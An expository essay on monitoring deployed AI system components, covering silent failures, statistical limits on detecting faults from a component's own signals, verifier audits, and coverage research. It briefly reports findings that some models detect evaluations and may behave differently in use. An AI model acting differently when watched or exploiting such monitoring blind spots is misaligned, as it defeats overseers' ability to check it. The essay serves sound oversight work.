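# Independent observers for checking that a deployed AI component does its job

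## What it means for a deployed component to perform its function

Monitoring a deployed AI system means checking that it still does what people installed it to do. Most such systems combine several parts, such as a language model, a search index, a filter, a store of past conversations, and tools that act on the outside world. Any one of these can stop doing its job while the rest keep working. An independent observer checks one of these parts using evidence and a standard of success that do not depend on the part being right. The need for such checks long predates AI, and one well-documented case involves a small light in the control room of a nuclear power plant.

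At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. The valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for over two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

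The President's Commission also found that the relief valve had stuck open a year earlier. The light was installed after that incident, so the plant already had a monitor for this exact failure, but it measured the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's actual position.

The temperature of the pipe downstream of the relief valve was other evidence. Plant procedure called for closing a backup valve once that pipe passed 130°F, but it had run well above 130°F for weeks, and nobody had closed the backup valve. No instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core. A gauge seemed unnecessary because the vessel that held the core was always full in normal operation, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Staff assumed that a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to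 the same cooling system, meant that the core was under water too. That morning the assumption was wrong, and the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

The light was one cause among several. The Commission judged that the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency water running, and it also found fault with training, procedures and management. Even so, the NRC's *Task II.D* called on plants to show the position of their relief and safety valves in the control room.

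### Component and intended effect

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, and a component as a smaller system inside it, which may have components of its own. A system's function is what people intend it to do. Its behaviour is what it does to carry out that function, and its service is that behaviour as perceived by a user, which can be another machine. A failure happens when the service departs from correct service, either because the system breaks its specification or because it keeps to a specification that describes the function badly. Nothing in the Commission's findings suggests that the valve light malfunctioned, but what it reliably showed was not what the operators needed.

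A component of a deployed AI system is a part with its own job. Its intended effect is the change outside the component that somebody installed it to produce. A component's activity is easy to mistake for this effect. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The gripper can close without holding the cup, and the robot can complete every washing motion successfully without getting the cup clean. Cleanliness, they write, "needs its own observable criterion", which somebody has to choose.

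### The customer-support assistant

In a customer-support assistant for an online shop, for example, a language model might write the replies with the help of four components. The retriever searches the shop's help pages and policies and passes the best matches to the model. The filter screens messages for harmful content, the memory keeps facts about customers between conversations, and the refund tool lets the model send money back.

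| Component | Job | Usual health signal | Effect that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retriever | Find the passages that bear on a question | Search time, share of searches that return passages, match scores | The model has the passage that answers the question, in its current version, when it writes the reply |
| Harmful-content filter | Stop abusive or dangerous messages | Messages scanned, messages blocked, error rate | Harmful text reaches nobody, and harmless text gets through |
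| Long-term memory | Carry facts about a customer forward | Successful writes, number of records stored | A later reply is better because of what the customer said earlier |
| Refund tool | Return money when shop policy allows it | Share of calls that end in a success code | The right sum reaches the right customer, once, and only where the policy allows it |

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. Last month, in another chat, she mentioned closing the bank account she paid with. The filter scans her message. The retriever fetches the returns policy, and the memory supplies the note about the bank account. The model concludes that the policy covers a cracked kettle and calls the refund tool, which sends a request to a payment company. She reads a polite reply saying the money is on its way.

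All of the health signals in the table are available within seconds of that exchange. The effects take longer and have to be checked elsewhere. Her new bank account will show whether she has her money, perhaps several days later. Whether the retriever did its job depends on the returns policy in force that day, which may differ from the page in the search index. The memory's record of her remark was useful only if the refund went to the new account instead of the closed one.

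An intended effect has to include what should not happen, which people tend to leave out. Otherwise, a badly broken component can satisfy it. A filter that blocked every message would keep out all the harmful ones but make the assistant useless. A refund tool that paid everyone who asked would please customers, at least at first.

### Monitors, derived signals and oracles

A monitor is any process that reports whether a component is working, such as a dashboard or an employee who reads twenty transcripts every Friday. This definition is deliberately broad. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise counts any type of measurement as monitoring.

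A derived signal is a measurement computed from the component's own outputs, counters, logs or statements. All the health signals in the table are derived signals. The definition includes statements because language models produce them. If the assistant writes "I have refunded your order", that sentence is a derived signal about the refund, just as a success code is. The valve light is also a derived signal if we treat the valve and its control circuit as a single component. Derived signals are easy to collect, and operators use them everywhere. However, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) claim in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, a paper on their own memory system for AI agents, that such a signal cannot detect the failure of the mechanism it comes from. This is a strong claim and needs its own argument.

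An oracle is the rule or source that determines what the correct result would have been. A monitor of the intended effect needs both an oracle and evidence of what did happen. For the refund, the payment company's statement shows that 40 dollars went to a certain account. The monitor also needs the order record and the shop's refund policy to establish that 40 dollars was the right amount and that this customer should have received it. For the retriever, an oracle could be a list of questions, each with the passage that answers it. For the memory, the transcript of the earlier chat would be enough. The filter's oracle is usually a person with a written content policy, and two careful people can apply the same policy to the same message and disagree.

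An oracle can be wrong, or right only in ordinary conditions. Operators at Three Mile Island took a high water level in the pressurizer to mean that the core was covered. That rule was a reliable oracle while the plant ran normally, but it failed during the accident, when the operators badly needed to know whether the core was covered. Many monitors have no oracle at all. For example, a count of stored memories can rise every day for a year without anyone having decided what makes a memory correct.

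### Silent failure

A silent failure is a failure that raises no signal a responsible person could act on. This definition closely follows Wu (2026), *When Errors Become Narratives*, a self-published study of one personal-assistant system by the person who built and runs it. Wu describes a failure "whose error signal never reaches a human in actionable form". By this definition, a failure can be silent even if the component logs it. In one of Wu's incidents, a component looked for a registry file in three places, but the production machine kept it somewhere else, so the component ran without its usual filtering for five days. It wrote a line about this to its log, but the line scrolled past and nobody read it.

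Some silent failures produce no error event. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe cases in their memory system where every step ran as designed but the result was useless. The definition covers silent failures with or without an error event, because the person responsible is in the same position either way.

It is arguable whether the stuck valve at Three Mile Island was a silent failure. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The hot pipe was in principle a signal that somebody could have acted on, but it had been hot for weeks. People can miss a failure among many signals about as easily as they can miss one that gives no signal, which is a reason to define "silent failure" by what a person could do rather than by whether an alarm exists.

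Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in which failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks kept passing during most of them, so long silent failures can happen even in a heavily tested system. The data can't be used to estimate how common silent failures are among all failures, because Wu collected only incidents with a silent phase and left out crashes that were immediately apparent.

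### Running, producing output, having the effect

An operator may want a monitor to check whether the process is running, whether it is producing output, or whether the intended effect is occurring. An operator who asks for one of these checks can easily get a different one.

Three Mile Island has an example of this as well, less famous than the light. When the main feedwater pumps stopped, emergency pumps started automatically, and an operator noticed that they were running. But the President's Commission found that valves on the emergency lines, which should have been open, were shut. The pumps ran and no water reached the steam generators until someone opened the valves, eight minutes into the accident. (The delay did not change the outcome much, though it added to the confusion.)

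If the shop's refund tool responds to a small request every minute, its process is running. A count of success codes shows that it is producing output. A third check, of customers' bank balances, is needed to show whether the refunds arrived. For the memory, the same three checks would be that the database accepts connections, that new records appear in it, and that a customer who explained her situation last month does not have to explain it again.

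Checking a component's output can mean counting it or reading it. In a follow-up study of the same assistant, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) argues that only a monitor that reads the content can detect some failures, because the system has turned an internal error into fluent, plausible text and the status codes look normal. Reading can catch failures that counting misses, but it may still not be enough, because rereading "your refund is on its way" won't establish whether it is true.

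The simple checks are still useful. A refund tool that is not running cannot issue refunds, and a process check will detect this within a minute, long before the first customer complains. When an expected effect does not occur, the simple checks also help locate the fault.

The NIST publication similarly distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it continues to work as intended. These are two of six categories that Rao and colleagues drew from three workshops and 87 papers, and they acknowledge that the categories overlap. Checking that a process is running is operational monitoring, checking that it has the intended effect is mostly functionality monitoring, and checking its output falls somewhere in between. One workshop participant remarked that it is "often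 unclear what exactly to monitor and how." A related distinction is between evidence that a mechanism is implemented, evidence that it is reachable and evidence that it is effective.

### Testing before release and observing after it

Everything so far could apply equally to a test bench or a live service, but tests on each can establish different things. Rao and colleagues define post-deployment as starting when a system enters at least partial working operation, and they treat measurement after that point as a complement to earlier evaluations.

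The main advantage of testing before release is that testers choose the questions, so they can write down the right answers beforehand to use as an oracle. They can also send the filter hundreds of threatening messages without exposing anyone to them, repeat a case fifty times to see how much the replies vary, and try refunds with pretend money. Live traffic offers little of this, and customers' questions come without correct answers to check against.

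What a test cannot contain is the situation the system will actually be in. Rao and colleagues point out that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled environments, that AI systems can respond differently to the same input, and that the variety of real interactions is too great to rehearse. They also cite findings that some models can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. For the shop's assistant, only observation after release can show:

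- whether customers ask the sort of questions that the testers thought of
- whether the refund tool has the permissions it needs on the real payment account
- whether the returns policy in the search index is still the shop's policy
- whether the memory helps in a conversation that takes place four months after the first.

Even mundane differences between the test machine and the live one can matter. Wu developed the personal assistant on Linux and ran it on a Mac, which lacks a standard Linux command for stopping programs that take too long. A safety wrapper relied on that command, so on the Mac it treated every tool as unavailable.

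A test before release also misses changes that happen later. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification of a system in use as development, so weekly changes to an assistant's model, instructions or help pages keep putting it in a state that nobody has tested. A component can also change without being modified. At Three Mile Island, two buildings had charcoal filters to catch radioactive iodine in the air. The plant had run them continuously instead of saving them for an accident, and by March 1979 they had lost part of their capacity. According to the President's Commission, the regulator had waived the required test of filter effectiveness for one building, and no such test was required for the other. Only a check during service could have shown how much capacity the filters had left.

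## Why a component's own signals can miss its failure

Bhardwaj and colleagues state their claim about derived signals without qualification: "a signal derived from the mechanism it evaluates cannot detect that mechanism's failure."

This claim is false if taken literally, because a program that crashes stops answering requests, and anyone waiting for an answer can notice. The paper is also less absolute elsewhere. It describes ten mechanisms in the memory system that were in place but ineffective or impossible to observe properly. The abstract calls all ten silent, but according to a later passage, only four gave no signal at all, and the other six failed loudly, partially or outside the running system. The paper's own check for a learner that has stopped learning exposed the fault by using a derived signal, numbers that the learner itself had stored.

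The same paper has a narrower principle called oracle independence, under which the standard for judging an effect must not depend on the mechanism that is supposed to produce it. This principle is about where the standard comes from, while the quoted sentence is about where the evidence comes from. Statistics can settle how much of the quoted claim is true.

### A ceiling on detection

Suppose a monitor reads only a component's output, Y, which could be a status code, a paragraph of text or a month of logs. A probability distribution P describes how often each value of Y occurs when the component works, and a second distribution, Q, describes how often each occurs after the component has failed.

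However complicated the monitor is, it raises an alarm exactly when Y falls in some set of values A. The false-alarm rate is P(A), the probability that a working component produces a value in A. The detection rate is Q(A), the probability that a failed component does. The monitor is useful only to the extent that Q(A) is larger than P(A).

Different monitors correspond to different choices of A, and some choices give a bigger gap than others. The biggest possible gap is the total variation distance between P and Q, which *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) describes as the largest difference that two probability measures can have on any event. No monitor can beat the biggest possible gap, so:

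detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P, Q)

The same limit applies to a monitor that sometimes decides at random. Such a monitor is a mixture of fixed rules, so its gap is an average of theirs and can't exceed the largest.

The distance between P, the distribution of a working component's outputs, and Q, that of a failed one's, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, working and failed components never produce the same output, so a perfect monitor is possible. Below 1, every monitor will sometimes raise false alarms or miss failures. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. The lemma also shows that total error is smallest when the monitor raises the alarm whenever the observed output is more likely under Q than under P.

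If a component's signals have the same distribution whether it is working or failing, no test of those signals can have a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) describes the same problem in audits that try to work out, from a language model's behaviour, whether it saw a benchmark's questions during training. The paper points out that if the exposure leaves no trace in anything the auditor can observe, every test's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to 1, so no test does better than a coin flip, however many questions the auditor uses.

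### Why further processing does not help

Processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to distinguish, a result known as the data-processing inequality (Luccioli, 2025, *Information theory in Lean*). This limits how much a smarter dashboard, or a language model that reads the logs, can learn from a weak signal.

Good processing of a component's signals can bring a monitor closer to the ceiling, which often helps a lot in practice, but it can't raise the ceiling. Suppose a dashboard averages Y over each day and raises an alarm when the average passes some limit. The original outputs that trigger the alarm form a set A, and the ceiling already covers every possible A. The same is true of a language model that reads the logs, however capable it is, as long as the logs are its only evidence about the component's state.

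Processing can remove information about a failure from a component's signals. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, the part that writes memories used one error message for three unrelated problems: a temporarily unavailable journal, a lock held by another process, and an error from the component that coordinates writes. That last error could mean that a safety check had correctly refused an outdated request. Because the message was always the same, no analysis of its text could tell the problems apart. The team fixed this at the source by naming the cause in the message.

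### A retriever with a 99.4% success rate

Suppose the shop's document retriever returns "success" on 99.5% of calls when it is working properly. Then the search index stops updating, and the retriever starts serving last month's policies. The monitor checks only the success codes, so all it records is a drop in the success rate to 99.4%.

For an output with two possible values, the total variation distance is the difference between the two success rates, here 0.1 percentage points. If the shop tolerates a 1% false-alarm rate on a healthy retriever, the monitor can detect the failure from one call with a probability of at most 1.1%.

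Evidence can build up over many calls. If the calls are independent, the order of the errors carries no information, so the best monitor only needs to count them.

| Calls watched | Average errors, healthy | Average errors, stale | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6 | about 3% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 60 | about 18% |
| 50,000 | 250 | 300 | about 77% |
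| 100,000 | 500 | 600 | about 97% |

The gap between the two average error counts grows in proportion to the number of calls, while the random scatter around each average grows only with the square root of that number. At 1,000 calls the averages differ by one error and the scatter is more than two, so the scatter hides the difference. At 100,000 calls they differ by 100 errors, well above the scatter of under 25.

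Shihab and colleagues give a planning formula that shows what drives these numbers. In simplified form, the number of observations needed is roughly

n ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the difference between the two per-call averages, σ is the scatter of individual healthy calls, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the operator's chosen false-alarm and detection rates. For 1% false alarms and 80% detection, they are 2.33 and 0.84. With Δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.07, the formula gives about 50,000 calls, close to the table. The formula is an approximation, and it proved unreliable for the small samples in the paper's own audits. Because Δ is squared, the number of calls needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. If only a tenth of the calls touched stale pages, Δ would be a tenth as large and the shop would need about five million calls.

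A shop with 2,000 searches a day would take 25 days to reach even 50,000 searches, and it would be quoting old policies to its customers all that time before it had a 77% chance of noticing.

The calls also have to be independent, and retries of the same search mostly aren't. A customer who asks the same question five times adds little more evidence than one who asks once. Shihab and colleagues count all repeated outputs for one benchmark question as a single observation to avoid inflating the apparent sample size.

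Now suppose the success rate stays at 99.5% after the index goes stale. This is arguably the more realistic case, because an old page is as easy to find as a new one. Both columns of averages in the table become identical, and the last column reads 1% in every row. A standard inequality makes the same point in general. *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) uses it in this form:

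TV over n observations ≤ √(n × KL / 2)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It adds up over independent observations, so if it is zero for one call, it is zero for any number of calls. When it isn't zero, the limit it places on detection is often loose. For the original retriever, it would allow about 22% detection at 1,000 calls, while a monitor can achieve only 3%. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the total variation distance over many observations that is correct up to constant factors.

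A large distance doesn't guarantee a good monitor either, partly because components can fail in more than one way. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives an example that also applies to the retriever's match scores. Suppose healthy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One fault confines them to the lower half and another to the upper half, so each fault is at distance 0.5 from healthy behaviour. A monitor that reads one score, with false alarms held to 1%, detects at least one of these faults no more than 1% of the time. The 1% limit covers alarms on both low and high scores, so allowing more false alarms on low scores leaves fewer for high ones. Even if the monitor uses the whole 1% to look for one fault, it catches that fault only 2% of the time, although the ceiling is 51%.

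### Own signals that do reveal failures

The strong claim holds exactly when the two distributions are equal, and approximately when they are close and observations are few. Many failures, such as crashes, impossible values and contradictions, do show up in a component's own signals, but a person may need prior knowledge to recognize them.

A crash is easy to detect because a working retriever nearly always answers within a second or two and a dead one never does. The distance between the two is close to 1, so a few unanswered calls are enough to tell them apart. The monitor does need to know, from outside the component, that an answer was due. This is trivial for a retriever that gets a request every few seconds, but for a job that is supposed to run once a week, the monitor needs the schedule.

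An error code can also report the wrong fault. One of the ten mechanisms in Bhardwaj and colleagues' paper was a gate that checked whether the memory store was available. It returned error 503, the standard web code for an unavailable service, on every route indefinitely, even though the store was working. A single record no longer met a condition that the gate tested, and ordinary use could break that condition again at any time. An operator would have known at once that something was wrong, but would have had to query the store directly to learn that it was working.

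Recognizing an impossible value requires some knowledge of what is possible. In an earlier version of their paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues reported that their governance controls, the checks and records around each write to memory, added about 1.7 milliseconds. They got this figure by timing writes with and without the controls and subtracting. When they repeated the measurements on a later release, the difference was negative. In one set, the median was 17.2 milliseconds with the controls and 51.1 without. The controls can only add work, so the subtraction couldn't be measuring the time they added, and the researchers withdrew the figure.

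I find the earlier number more worrying than the later one.

The same faulty method produced both the impossible value and the 1.7 millisecond figure, which was published because it looked reasonable. Even the impossible value didn't show what the fault was. The researchers proposed two explanations, found both were wrong, and declined to offer a third.

It takes a second source to contradict a component's own report. According to the footer of a nightly summary that Wu describes, the assistant had analysed nineteen sources in depth. Four of them had never reached the language model, because an earlier step cut the list off alphabetically. The footer would have looked the same if all nineteen had arrived, so only a comparison with what the model actually received could show the discrepancy.

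In another of Wu's incidents, two jobs passed unsupported options to the program that writes to the assistant's knowledge base. The program discarded the content, saved a note containing only the first option, printed "recorded" and returned success. It did this 327 times over about five months. The operator discovered the failure while checking something unrelated, when a count that should have been positive came back as zero. The program printed "recorded" whether or not it had worked, so that message couldn't reveal the failure. Anyone who opened one of the notes and knew what it should contain would have seen that it was wrong.

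When two sources contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Wu found that on a day when every job failed to parse its input, the assistant's automated observer would have recorded no serious anomalies while a separate watchdog raised an alert. The observer's list of failure codes was out of date, so anyone who trusted its permanent record over the alert would have dismissed a real failure.

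### The corrected claim

An observer can detect a failure from a component's own signals only if the failure changes those signals and the observer knows from another source what they look like when the component is working properly.

The first condition follows from the ceiling on detection. The second concerns where a monitor's knowledge of P and Q comes from. It is not a theorem about total variation, since the ceiling applies even to a monitor that knows both perfectly. Shihab and colleagues point out that in their audits, if nothing fixes what clean behaviour looks like, an auditor can relabel any observed behaviour as clean. The shop has the same problem if its healthy success rate varies between 99.3% and 99.6% with the state of the network, because a reading of 99.4% then can't show whether the component is working properly, even after a million calls.

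Shihab and colleagues also show how easy it is to get the baseline wrong. They continued training a small language model on text that included benchmark material in several forms, including answers without the questions. The model appeared to show traces of having seen the answers. But when they compared it with matched copies trained without any benchmark material, they found that the apparent traces were drift in the baseline.

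The second condition also explains why Bhardwaj and colleagues could tell from the learner's stored numbers that it had stalled. They knew the starting values and that real feedback should normally change them, and neither fact depended on the learner working. Methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy without labelled examples also use outside knowledge, in the form of assumptions about how the data may have changed.

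The shop should therefore look for evidence that changes when the retriever fails. Suppose the monitor reads the retrieved passage instead of the success code, and the shop changed its returns policy on Monday. On Tuesday, a healthy retriever returns the new wording and a stale one returns the old. The distance between those outputs is close to 1, so a single question about returns can reveal a failure that the success codes would take weeks to show. The passage is still the retriever's own output, but a monitor without the new policy cannot detect that the old passage is out of date, because it is written in good English and answers the question.

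### Wu's audit of the verifiers

Between 18 August and 30 September 2026, Wu audited the personal assistant's own checking code by asking, "what would this say if the thing it verifies had already failed?" That question is about Q. Operators see P most days, because nothing is broken, and can easily forget that a green light is informative only if it would have been another colour had the component failed.

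The audit found eight verifiers that could falsely reassure their operator. One checked a chained audit log and returned "ok" when the whole log was gone. Each entry in such a log typically contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks a link in the chain. The verifier presumably looked for broken links and found none because the log had no entries.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' memory system also keeps a chained log, but a separate file records how many entries the log should have and the fingerprint of the last one. With this record, a missing log can be distinguished from an intact one. The simpler check could not do this because it had no outside record of how many entries to expect. The file sits on the same machine, and Bhardwaj and colleagues state that the protection works only while the file survives.

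Two more of Wu's verifiers treated a missing measurement as a good result. A scan for leaked passwords and keys printed "no leaks" even when the scanner couldn't run. A check on service targets passed two metrics that nobody had measured, because a placeholder value had replaced the measurement.

Other checks tested the wrong thing. A program meant to verify the knowledge base ran in production only in the mode that resets its baseline. If something had emptied the knowledge base, the program would have taken the empty version as its new baseline and reported it intact the next morning. A weekly health line stayed green for three months while it tested the last backup model in the chain instead of the main one. A critical alert for a total loss of the language model searched the logs for a phrase that the monitored program had never written.

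The remaining two weren't available when needed. A tool for capturing logs after a failure looked for one log that nothing in the code wrote. When a service hung, the situation the tool was built for, a time limit stopped the tool and discarded the logs it had already collected. A weekly monitor for software upgrades had existed only in the documentation for four months, with no schedule and no way to send an alert.

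Wu's automated observer couldn't have caught any of these eight faults, because it reads the text that the assistant produces for its user and the faults didn't show up there. Wu doesn't report how many verifiers the audit covered, so the eight cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Several of the faults were dormant. For example, the knowledge base check would have approved an empty knowledge base, but Wu doesn't report that anyone ever emptied it.

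Wu's question takes little effort to ask, and it also applies to the shop's assistant. If the payment company accepts a refund request and the customer's bank later rejects the transfer, the refund tool will still have returned a success code. If the tool crashes, it stops answering requests. A process check therefore passes Wu's question for crashes but fails it for refunds that never arrive, so an operator has to ask the question separately for each kind of failure that matters.

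Someone who reads the code to predict whether an alert will work can get it wrong. The alert that searched for a nonexistent phrase passed its unit test because the test supplied the phrase. Shutting off the language model for a minute would have shown that the alert didn't work.

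## Implemented, reachable and effective

Someone asked "do we have a check for this?" about Wu's assistant could have answered "yes" because of a monitor that existed only in the documentation, a verifier that never ran in its checking mode, or an alert that searched for the wrong phrase.

A mechanism is implemented if it exists in the deployed code or configuration. It is reachable if some live path through the system leads to it, and effective if it produces its intended effect under the conditions its designers built it for. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat these as three separate questions. Searching the code can show that a mechanism exists, and tracing function calls can show that something reaches it, but neither method can show that it is effective.

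Their memory system contains a good example. It should forget facts from less trusted sources faster, using this formula:

effective forgetting rate = λ × (1 + κ × (1 − τ))

Here λ is the normal forgetting rate, τ is the trust in the source, with 1 meaning full trust, and κ sets how much distrust speeds up forgetting. The formula is in the code, and the system calls it for every fact. But before looking up a source's trust, the code checks whether the table of facts has a column for the author. The table doesn't, so the code assumes full trust and sets τ to 1. The bracket then equals 1, and every fact fades at the normal rate, so the feature has no effect. The fallback is sensible in itself, because it lets the software open older databases.

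### What each kind of evidence leaves open

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search of code or configuration | The mechanism exists in the version searched | Whether that version is the live one, and whether anything calls the mechanism |
| Call graph drawn from the code | A route leads to the mechanism | Whether live data and settings ever let the system take that route |
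| Trace or coverage record from live use | The mechanism ran during the recorded period | Whether it changed anything |
| Unit test | It gives the right result for the inputs in the test | Whether live inputs look like those |
| Comparison with and without it, on a test bench | It changes the outcome there | Whether it does the same in deployment |
| Comparison with and without it, in live traffic | Its effect on the cases that the traffic contained | Its effect on rare cases that did not come up |

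Even the check in the first row can go wrong. The documented command for running the memory system's benchmarks pointed to an installation of a three-year-old release, so anyone who followed the instructions would have tested the wrong software.

Evidence about reachability is also conclusive in only one direction. A mechanism that needs a database column can't have run on a live database that has never had that column, but if the column exists, the mechanism may still never have run. Similarly, a live trace that contains a mechanism proves that the system can reach it, but a mechanism may be missing from a trace just because no request needed it that week.

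Bhardwaj and colleagues grade the evidence for their own features in a table. A plain tick means an experiment supports the claim. A tick with a dagger means the team only inspected the code and ran unit tests, and an empty-set sign means the system reaches the mechanism but the mechanism has never changed an outcome. The table also covers six rival systems, but those scores come from public documentation, which is weaker evidence than even a code search.

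### From a fault to a failed test

Software testers arrived at the same distinction by asking why a test can execute faulty code and still pass.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, estimates three probabilities for each section of a program: that the section is executed, that it affects the program's internal data, and that the affected data changes the output. The title stands for propagation, infection and execution. Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt's textbook *Introduction to Software Testing* adds a further requirement, which is that the test must look at the part of the output that is wrong. The chance that a test exposes a fault is then a product:

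P(reached) × P(data corrupted, if reached) × P(output wrong, if corrupted) × P(noticed, if wrong)

Suppose the shop's refund tool applies the wrong tax rate to orders paid for with gift vouchers. One test in ten uses such an order. In half of those, the goods are untaxed, so the wrong rate makes no difference. In a fifth of the rest, a later step caps the refund at the price paid, which happens to correct the amount. Of the tests that end with a wrong amount, a quarter compare it with the right one, and the others check only for a success code. The chance that a given test exposes the fault is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 1%. A coverage report would mark the faulty line as tested after one voucher order.

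The last factor can be small. Coppik (2020), in a thesis on injecting faults into software, traced how errors spread through modules of the Linux kernel and found that the usual ways of judging such tests misclassified a substantial fraction of the runs that seemed successful. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, an undated blog post from a company that sells software-analysis tools, compares small tests of single functions with tests of a whole application. The small tests checked most of the functions they executed. A whole-application test typically runs hundreds or thousands of functions, but the results for these tests varied widely, and the worst suite had a bug discovery rate of 28.5%. A conversation with the shop's assistant resembles a whole-application test, because one polite reply can exercise all four components without showing whether any of them did its job.

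A mechanism must meet the same three conditions as a fault to affect the outcome. The system must reach it, it must change something, and that change must carry through to the outcome. The system reached the trust-weighted forgetting formula for every fact, but the formula never changed anything because it always multiplied by 1.

### Coverage and the effectiveness of tests

Coverage is the share of a program that its tests execute, and many teams treat it as a measure of how good the tests are. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this practice using five open-source Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew random sets, or suites, of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on from each program's existing tests, with 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in all.

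The study used mutation testing to measure how well a test suite finds faults. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a deleted function call. The suite detects a changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails on it. The raw score is the share of all mutants that the suite detects. The normalized score counts only mutants in code that the suite executed, so it measures how often the tests detected a fault in code they ran.

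The table gives the correlation between statement coverage (the share of statements that the tests run) and each score, before controlling for suite size. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Program | Coverage and raw score | Coverage and normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
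| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB, a database program, is the exception. Its higher-coverage suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the mutants in it.

Most of these correlations are high partly because bigger suites both cover more code and find more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of equal size, the correlation always fell, generally to moderate for the raw score and low for the normalized one. For Joda Time it dropped from at least 0.80 to almost nothing, but for Apache POI the raw-score correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.85, high enough to be useful. Stricter kinds of coverage, which require tests to exercise every branch or combination of conditions, ranked the suites almost identically and so added little. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage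 to find under-tested code and advise against setting it as a target.

The study assumed that any mutant the full set of tests missed was harmless. This excluded 35% of the mutants in Apache POI, some of which were probably real faults. The random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger link between coverage and effectiveness. Eight of the twelve studies the paper reviews found some link that did not depend on the size of the test suite.

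Another paper at the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), was more favourable to coverage. It compared many projects rather than many suites within a project, because a developer usually has one suite and wants to know whether it is good. Statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite would detect. A year later, a researcher in mutation analysis published *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), concerned by online discussions of Inozemtseva and Holmes's result and of their suggestion that mutation scores might replace coverage. That suggestion needs other evidence, because their study used mutation scores to define effectiveness.

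One reasonable objection to holding size constant is that people usually raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing only suites of equal size removes much of what coverage does in practice. Holmes returned to the problem with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020). They compared coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing and proposed a way to estimate how likely a set of tests is to detect a given fault.

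The dispute is about how well coverage predicts whether tests will find faults. Both sides can accept that a test can't find a fault in code it never runs, and that running the code is not enough. For a deployed component, a live trace provides the same kind of evidence as coverage. If the trace shows that the shop's memory was never queried, the memory isn't helping anyone, but a thousand queries a day don't show that it is helping.

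### The wording of assessors and auditors

People who inspect security controls, such as access rules and backups, make similar distinctions. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the public draft of Special Publication 800-53A, Revision 5, tells assessors to determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". It adds that assessments are not about checklists or generating paperwork to pass audits. NIST's announcement of the final version described controls that "are implemented, meet stated control objectives, and achieve the desired security and privacy outcomes."

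"Implemented correctly" is stricter than "implemented", and "producing the desired outcome" is close to "effective". "Operating as intended" has no exact counterpart. It requires more than reachability, because a control that runs and misbehaves would fail it. It can also be ambiguous. The trust fallback in the memory system did what its programmer intended, but the forgetting feature as a whole did not do what its designers intended. Assessors could disagree about whether the feature operated as intended, but it clearly did not produce the desired outcome, since distrust of a source never made a fact fade faster.

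Financial auditors distinguish between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control is effective in design if it would prevent or catch the errors it is meant for when operated as prescribed. It is effective in operation if people did operate it that way. The American accountants' standard for SOC 3 reports, which organizations publish about their controls, requires management to assert in writing that controls were "suitably designed and operating" throughout a stated period, as quoted in The Art of Service's *control effectiveness*.

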